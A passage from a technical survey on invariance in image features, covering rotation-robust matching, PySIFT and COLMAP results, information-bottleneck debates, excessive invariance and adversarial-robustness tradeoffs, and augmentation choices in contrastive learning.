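| LoMa, no rotated training | 83.6 | 81.2 | 68.7 | 44.3 |
| LoMa, matcher trained on rotations | 83.4 | 82.9 | 69.1 | 68.1 |
| LoMa, descriptor and matcher trained on rotations | 83.2 | 82.8 | 68.4 | 68.0 |

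In about a quarter of the pairs, both images are turned by the same angle. A matcher that worked only on those pairs would keep a quarter of its upright score, which for SuperPoint with LightGlue is about 19 outdoors and 12 indoors. The older systems scored little better than this, so they must have failed on most pairs whose angles differed.

Even without training on rotated images, LoMa scored 81.0 on the rotated outdoor pairs when trained on all 17 datasets, compared with 29.1 when trained only on MegaDepth. Nordström and colleagues suggest that the gap is partly because the larger collection contains aerial pictures, which have no fixed upright direction. But varied data was not enough for matching astronauts' photographs to satellite images, where LoMa scored 18.8 without training on rotated images and 42.4 or 47.7 with it.

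Rotated training lowered the upright outdoor score by less than half a point. Nordström and colleagues also report that it helped on WxBS, a set of 37 upright image pairs with extreme changes. Their table supports this only for the version in which just the matcher was trained on rotations, where the score rose from 68.7 to 71.2. When the descriptor was also trained on rotations, the score fell to 65.5. With so few pairs, neither change is strong evidence.

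### Estimating size and angle from both images

SIFT gives each keypoint a size and an angle, which SuperPoint and LoMa leave out. *A-LoMa* (Nordström, Bökman and colleagues, 2026) adds them back, along with the stretching caused by a tilted surface. This information is useful for reconstruction because two matches that include it, instead of the usual five, can determine the relative position of two calibrated cameras.

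A-LoMa gives each keypoint a two-by-two matrix that describes its patch. If two matched keypoints have matrices A in the first image and B in the second, the transformation from the first patch to the second is BA⁻¹. Lowe's program compared the sizes and angles of matched keypoints in the same way when it voted for an object's position.

However, the matrices depend on both images. Nordström and colleagues found that a keypoint's matrix changed substantially when they replaced the other image. The training error depends only on BA⁻¹, so rotating both patches by a further 10 degrees would not change it. A-LoMa therefore measures the relation between two patches, whereas SIFT finds a standard form for each patch separately.

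Comparing the images made the estimates much more accurate. A-LoMa's smallest version had a median rotation error of 0.58 degrees for LoMa's matches on outdoor photographs, compared with 2.39 degrees for networks that used only small patches. Giving the network the rest of the keypoint's own image roughly halved the overall error, and adding the other image halved it again.

New layers could not recover the rotation angle from a fixed version of LoMa with rotation-invariant features, because those features had discarded the necessary information. When Nordström and colleagues trained the features as well, the network estimated the angle accurately and still matched rotated pictures.

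### PySIFT

In *PySIFT*, Sivakumar, Rahman and Matta (2026) make the strongest recent argument for hand-crafted features. They wrote a version of SIFT that runs entirely on a graphics processor, added DSP-SIFT's pooling over several sizes, and took the square root of the descriptor's normalised numbers, which reduces the influence of large ones. They then replaced individual steps with learned ones, including OriNet, a network that estimates orientation. The HPatches column gives the share of matches within ten pixels of the right place, and the other two give scores for camera positions estimated from photographs of landmarks.

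| Method | HPatches | IMC Phototourism | MegaDepth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV's SIFT | 0.897 | 0.506 | 0.232 |
| PySIFT | 0.919 | 0.517 | 0.288 |
| PySIFT with OriNet | 0.897 | 0.464 | 0.253 |
| PySIFT with HardNet | 0.892 | 0.387 | 0.189 |
| PySIFT with LightGlue | 0.921 | 0.517 | 0.286 |
| SuperPoint + LightGlue | 0.975 | 0.485 | 0.216 |

OpenCV's ordinary SIFT also beat HardNet in all three columns, so the extra pooling cannot be the only reason that PySIFT beat HardNet. This is evidence in favor of SIFT's descriptor when it is used on SIFT's own keypoints.

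The comparison with SuperPoint is much weaker. SuperPoint came first on HPatches, where it used LightGlue, but on the two outdoor sets it used only the ratio test, according to a footnote. LightGlue makes a large difference to other learned features. In the *LoMa* tests, it raised ALIKED's score from 71.7 to 79.3 outdoors and from 25.0 to 43.5 indoors. The outdoor results therefore do not show that SIFT beats SuperPoint as people normally use it.

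Sivakumar and colleagues also contradict themselves about learned matching. In their abstract they recommend combining SIFT with a learned matcher where the geometry requires it, and in their discussion they credit LightGlue with improving every accuracy measure. Elsewhere they write that it adds no measurable benefit, which is what their table shows. They also report that LightGlue takes 186 milliseconds per pair, yet their complete system with LightGlue processed 11.09 IMC pairs per second, or one every 90 milliseconds. They explain that LightGlue stops early on easy pairs, but it may not have run in this test at all, which would also explain why the scores hardly changed.

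PySIFT also gave exactly the same output in 100 runs. Graphics processors often add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding and makes results differ slightly from run to run. PySIFT avoids this by fixing the order. Such consistency matters in medicine and other fields where people need to reproduce a result exactly.

### Reconstructing whole scenes

Chui and colleagues tested SIFT in the task for which people now use it most, reconstructing a scene from many photographs. They ran COLMAP, the standard open-source program for this, once with SIFT and once with matches from eLoFTR, a learned matcher that has no separate keypoint detector. The table gives the percentage of image pairs for which the direction from one camera to the other was correct to within 5 degrees:

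| Method | DTU | Mip-NeRF 360 | ETH3D | IMC2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLMAP with SIFT | 74.6 | 100.0 | 95.8 | 82.5 |
| COLMAP with eLoFTR | 97.1 | 99.8 | 72.8 | 84.3 |
| MASt3R with alignment | 97.7 | 75.2 | 68.8 | 76.3 |
| VGGT | 99.9 | 95.3 | 65.0 | 82.4 |

SIFT was far behind on DTU, which shows single objects, and far ahead on ETH3D. On Mip-NeRF 360, which has more than a hundred photographs per scene, its results left no room for improvement. It did much worse on ten-frame video sequences, where COLMAP scored 46.5 with SIFT and 80.9 with eLoFTR on a related measure.

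The result on ETH3D may have more to do with how COLMAP uses matches than with their quality. COLMAP links matches into tracks, which follow one point through many photographs. SIFT finds its keypoints in each photograph separately, so the same keypoint can match in every pair. As the survey explains, matchers like eLoFTR place their points differently depending on the other photograph in the pair, which breaks up the tracks. Chui and colleagues' program does not use tracks, and when they gave it matches from SIFT and four learned methods, SIFT came last on most measures.

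### What COLMAP recommends

COLMAP still defaults to SIFT features and to a simple nearest-descriptor search with a ratio test for matching, according to the *Feature Extraction and Matching* page of its 2026 documentation. The page's example command sets the ratio limit to 0.8, the value Lowe chose.

COLMAP's FAQ for version 4.0.2 calls SIFT "the most widely tested and robust choice". It recommends SIFT for photographs that overlap well, have enough texture and were taken in similar light, and suggests ALIKED for scenes with little overlap or texture, or with drastic changes of lighting. To get more matches, it advises turning on DSP-SIFT's pooling and the correction for tilt, both off by default. It says LightGlue usually increases the share of correct matches, for SIFT as well as ALIKED, contrary to PySIFT's table.

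COLMAP 4.0 added ALIKED and LightGlue (*COLMAP 4.0 Introduces Major Performance and Infrastructure Updates*), and version 4.2.0 added LoMa. Rubloff's *COLMAP 4.2.0 Adds Multi-Component Global Mapping and LoMa Learned Matching* describes LoMa as an additional option and mentions no change to the default.

Part of SIFT's appeal is practical. It runs with or without a graphics processor, while ALIKED and LightGlue require COLMAP to be built with an additional software component. SIFT also handles rotated photographs without help. ALIKED and LightGlue tolerate rotation poorly, so COLMAP uses the orientation that the camera stored with the photograph to work out which way was down.

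## How much a feature should ignore

A feature can be too invariant, as Hu noticed with the digits 6 and 9. The principal-axis method requires μ₃₀ to be positive. A half-turn reverses the sign of every third-order moment, so this rule turns one of the two digits upside down and makes it look like the other.

With Hu's limit of 45 degrees, the method accepts either sign of μ₃₀, so the signs of the third-order moments can distinguish a 6 from a 9, whose second-order moments are the same. A digit tilted by 30 degrees still comes out upright, but one tilted by 60 degrees comes out on its side. This works for house numbers, which are nearly upright, but would not work for billiard balls, which can lie at any angle. Their makers underline the 6 and the 9 for this reason.

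### Keeping only what the label needs

In *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, Achille and Soatto express the ideal amount of invariance in terms of mutual information, which measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a picture shows a 3 or a 4 at one of four quarter-turns, and all eight pictures are equally likely. Identifying the picture takes 3 bits, 1 for the digit and 2 for the orientation.

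| Feature | Bits about the picture | Bits about the digit | Bits about the orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| The digit, and whether it lies on its side | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The digit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The orientation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature is sufficient if it has as much information about the label as the picture does. It is minimal if no other sufficient feature has less information about the picture. When the label is the digit, the first three features are sufficient, but only the third is minimal. When the label is instead the picture's orientation, the fourth feature is the minimal sufficient one, and the digit becomes the nuisance.

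The same measure shows how much information a fully invariant feature loses about whether a digit is a 6 or a 9. If half of the digits are upside down, the picture has no information about which digit the writer meant, so the feature loses nothing. If only 10% are upside down, the picture has 0.53 bits of that information, and the feature loses all of it.

Achille and Soatto prove that discarding information produces invariance. Write x for the picture, y for the label, z for a sufficient feature and n for a nuisance, which by their definition has no information about the label. Then

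I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y)

where I is the mutual information. The feature has I(z; x) bits about the picture and uses I(x; y) of them for the label, so anything it retains about the nuisance has to fit into the rest. For the first three features in the table, the right-hand side is 2, 1 and 0 bits, exactly what each retains about the orientation. If the picture fully determines the label, a sufficient feature is as invariant as possible precisely when it is minimal.

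This suggests a way to train networks without listing the nuisances. Training adds a penalty for information to the usual error, and the network must still keep what it needs to predict the label. Achille and Soatto penalized the information that the weights contain about the training data, which under their assumptions also limits what the features retain about a new picture. They tested this on handwritten digits partly covered by ten small squares. As they strengthened the penalty, the features retained less information about where the squares were and the same amount about the digit. A second network estimated these amounts, with no guarantee of accuracy.

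Their theory covers a single task. It does not address using the features for another task, where the discarded information may be essential.

### Whether training compresses

Ordinary training has no such penalty, but Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed in 2017 that networks trained this way still compress their inputs. According to the review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), their information-bottleneck account of deep learning describes a short phase in which a network takes in information about its inputs, followed by a much longer one in which it discards what it does not need for the labels. They argued that the second phase explains why deep networks do well on new data.

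In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues disputed most of the original account. They found compression in networks whose units level off for large inputs, but not in networks with the more common ReLU units, which set negative values to zero and leave positive ones unchanged. They also found no causal link between compression and performance on new data. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) summarises their examples, in which some networks compress but still do badly on new data, and two networks that don't compress can differ widely in performance. Compression also appeared when Saxe and colleagues trained networks without the randomness that the original account had given as its cause.

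Part of the difficulty is measuring how much information a network loses. A network without noise often gives slightly different numbers for any two pictures, so the measured loss depends on how coarsely the researcher rounds those numbers. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, note that other researchers did find compression with ReLU units, and that the choice of estimator strongly affects the results. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) uses a different definition and reports compression phases where the standard one shows none.

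Spiridonov and colleagues measured how much of the variation in small patches of a layer's input a linear formula could reconstruct from the layer's output, which avoided the need to estimate mutual information. In seven of nine ImageNet networks, the share fell from about 100% in the first layer they compared to between 10% and 40% in the last. The best predictor of this share was how many independent directions of input each layer had to compress into its outputs. Layers with random weights lost information too, so a good part of the loss comes from the network's design.

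This dispute over whether ordinary training compresses does not affect Achille and Soatto's inequality. Saxe and colleagues also found that when part of the input was irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers compressed that part, even though their total information about the input could keep rising. This compression happened while the network was fitting the labels, not in a separate phase. A network can therefore become less sensitive to a nuisance without compressing the input overall.

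### Fewer examples

The main practical argument for invariance is that it reduces the amount of training data needed. In *Unsupervised learning of invariant representations with low sample complexity*, Anselmi, Leibo and colleagues (2013) conjecture that changes such as position, size and viewpoint cause most of the difficulty of recognising objects. Once those changes are removed, a few labelled examples should be enough, perhaps only one.

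The proof that invariance reduces the number of training examples needed covers only shifts and linear classifiers. A linear classifier has one weight per pixel, and the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to the number of weights, so invariance to shifts divides the examples needed by the square of the ratio of image width to object width. A convolutional network would presumably gain less, because it already shares its weights across positions.

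In an experiment that goes further than their proof, they rendered three-dimensional models of cars and airplanes and classified each picture by the most similar training example. One training picture per class was enough for good performance when all the pictures had the same viewpoint, lighting, position and size, but the classifier needed many more when these varied. However, the computer models supplied the standard views, and Moses and Ullman's theorem rules out a general invariant that could replace them. The experiment therefore shows how much perfect invariance would help but doesn't show that a program can achieve it.

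Anselmi and colleagues also propose a way for a program to handle a new object from a single picture. Comparing a rotated picture with an upright template gives the same number as comparing the upright picture with the template rotated the other way. A program that has stored many rotated views of its templates can therefore compute rotation-invariant features of a new object without rotated pictures of that object.

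### Different pictures with the same answer

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, examined what a trained classifier ignores. They built a network that can run backwards because it turns each picture into an equally long list of numbers without losing information. A thousand of these numbers are the scores for the ImageNet categories, and the classifier ignores the rest.

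They then combined the scores from one photograph with the unused numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. The network was about as accurate as the standard ResNet-18; its first guess was wrong for 29.5% of the test photographs, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18. ResNet-152 cannot run backwards, so they gradually adjusted pictures until the scores nearly matched, and found the same problem.

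Any function that reduces a photograph to 1,000 numbers must give some different pictures the same result. Surprisingly, the pictures that shared a result included recognisable pictures of different things. These pictures are artificial, though, and the test does not show how often such failures occur with real photographs.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training error, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using all the evidence. Suppose every 3 in the training set has a brick background and every 4 has grass. The background alone is then a minimal sufficient feature, so a network can ignore the digit's shape. Achille and Soatto's result does not rule this out, because a background that predicts the label does not count as a nuisance. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) extends the theory to factors that depend on one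 another. It proves that other factors do not affect a minimal feature once the factor it represents is known. But if the digit and the background always change together, the background feature satisfies this condition too.

### Unintended cues

Jacobsen and colleagues tested this case by adding a second cue to handwritten digits. In one version, the position of a single pixel on the left border gave the digit away. In the other, each digit had its own type of background texture. For the test, they removed the pixel or paired the textures with digits at random. All the networks made errors on at most about 0.5% of pictures with the cue intact. Without it, they made many more (guessing would give 90%):

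| Cue in training | ResNet | Invertible network | Invertible network with new training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 73.8% | 57.1% | 34.7% |
| Background texture | 87.8% | 73.7% | 60.0% |

The ResNet's result with textures is close to guessing, so it must have ignored the digits almost completely.

The new training error adds a second classifier that is trained to predict the digit from the unused numbers. The main network is trained to make that prediction impossible, which moves all the information about the digit into its scores. This reduced the error rates considerably, but only to 35% and 60%. The scores then contain both the shape and the cue, and there is no way to tell from the training pictures which of the two will remain reliable.

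Geometric invariance does not stop a feature from relying on background texture. Brick is still brick after a shift, a rotation or a change of size, so a feature that records only the texture can be invariant to all three. Averaging over the transformations preserves the texture cue, and converting the image to a standard form moves the background along with the object. If every 3 in the training set is on brick, every rotated copy will be too. Random shifts would probably weaken the one-pixel cue, because it depends on the pixel's position, but separating a digit from its texture requires examples on other backgrounds.

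### Robustness to small changes

Trying to make networks more reliable can also make them too invariant. An adversarial example is a picture altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. The usual defence trains the network to give the same answer after any change up to a certain size, such as 0.4 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

The size of a change does not determine whether it matters. Suppose that changing each pixel by up to 0.3 can turn a 3 into a 5, while some other change of 0.4 leaves it a 3. A network that keeps its answer for all changes up to 0.4 will call the 5 a 3. If it keeps its answer only for changes below 0.3, it may misclassify the 3 after the harmless change. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that finding a measure of size without this problem is as hard as solving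 the classification task.

They tested the consequences on handwritten digits. For each of 100 digits, a program found the most similar picture of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within the limit. They also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. With a limit of 0.4, 37% of the automatic changes and 88% of the manual ones succeeded.

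When automatic changes to a digit led people to give it a new label, an ordinary network agreed with that label 51% of the time. The five networks built to resist small changes agreed 8 to 27% of the time. Another network was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of the test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the hand-made examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The guarantee held, but it also covered some changes that turn one digit into another.

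Adding small rotations and shifts to the training made the robust networks agree with people more often, but those trained to resist large changes still did worse than the ordinary network.

Tramèr and colleagues used digits because no one could yet train strongly robust networks for harder pictures, so their evidence for photographs consists of examples. In one, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the pixels by the same total amount as barely visible noise. They also cite an apparently conflicting 2019 result. Jacobsen and colleagues had found pictures with different content that produce nearly the same scores, but Engstrom and colleagues showed that such pictures are hard to find for robust networks. This is compatible with what Tramèr and colleagues found, because two pictures can produce different scores while the same score is highest for both.

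### Features that lost colour or orientation

Contrastive training, which teaches a network to give similar features to altered views of the same picture, requires someone to choose the alterations before the later tasks are known. In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of that choice with MoCo, a method similar to SimCLR. They trained it on about 125,000 photographs in 100 ImageNet categories, froze the features, and trained linear classifiers on them to name the object or to tell which of four quarter-turns the picture had.

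| Training | Correct orientation | Correct category |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo without rotation | 61.1% | 81.0% |
| MoCo, each view rotated separately | 43.3% | 79.4% |
| MoCo, both views rotated by the same angle | 45.5% | 78.1% |
| Xiao and colleagues' method, with rotation | 65.2% | 80.2% |

Adding rotation lowered orientation accuracy by 18 points and did not improve category accuracy either. Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to the network discarding the angle. But in the third row, the two views had the same angle, so the network had no need to ignore it, and orientation accuracy was still almost as low. Much of the loss may come simply from training on rotated pictures. A network that has seen only upright photographs probably produces unusual features for rotated ones, which makes the rotation easy to detect.

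The effect of an alteration also varies between categories. *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning* (2022) reports that random colour changes help with most ImageNet categories but harm the features for flowers, while rotation does the opposite. *Feature Dropout* (2022) notes that standard colour and brightness changes can remove what a task needs, such as the colours of a bird species or the brightness that indicates the time of day. It also questions whether invariance explains why training with these changes works. If the aim were to ignore colour, every picture could be turned grey, but people avoid this because many tasks need colour.

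### Choosing what to discard, and when

One remedy is to adjust the range of transformations to the data. Hu did this by hand, and Varma and Ray did it by learning weights for descriptors with different invariances. For augmentation, Bouyahia and colleagues propose measuring how far the transformations move a picture on average and using this distance to choose limits such as the maximum rotation. They did not use the distance to learn a range automatically in their experiments. They also cite evidence that augmentation can improve some classes and harm others, in which case any single range is a compromise.

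Another approach is to keep features equivariant and discard information only at the end. The failure to recover rotation angles from LoMa's rotation-invariant features supports this, as does the hybrid ViT-H's small advantage over the invariant one on upright photographs. But the hybrid did much worse on rotated pictures, so keeping the information does not by itself ensure that later layers learn when to ignore it.

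The training task also affects how equivariant and invariant a network's features are. Lin and colleagues found that equivariance, which declines with depth in classifiers, tends to recover in the later layers of segmentation networks, whose task requires position information. A network trained for two tasks scored higher on both equivariance and invariance than networks trained for either task alone.

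A third option is to learn features with different invariances, so that each task can use the ones that suit it. Xiao and colleagues give their network several sets of output features. One set is invariant to every alteration, and each of the others keeps one property, such as colour, because the views it is trained to match always share that property. The shared layers below have to preserve the information that all these sets use. A later classifier can use either the shared layers or all the sets together.

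On a collection of 1,010 species, MoCo scored 36.2%, the shared features 44.0%, and all the sets together 46.1%. On the 100 ImageNet categories, MoCo scored 81.0%, the shared features 79.2%, and all the sets together 81.2%. Keeping more information did not always help. When rotation was the added alteration, the shared features raised accuracy on objects in unusual poses from 29.2% to 34.2%, but lowered it from 48.2% to 42.7% on pictures degraded by noise, blur and similar damage.
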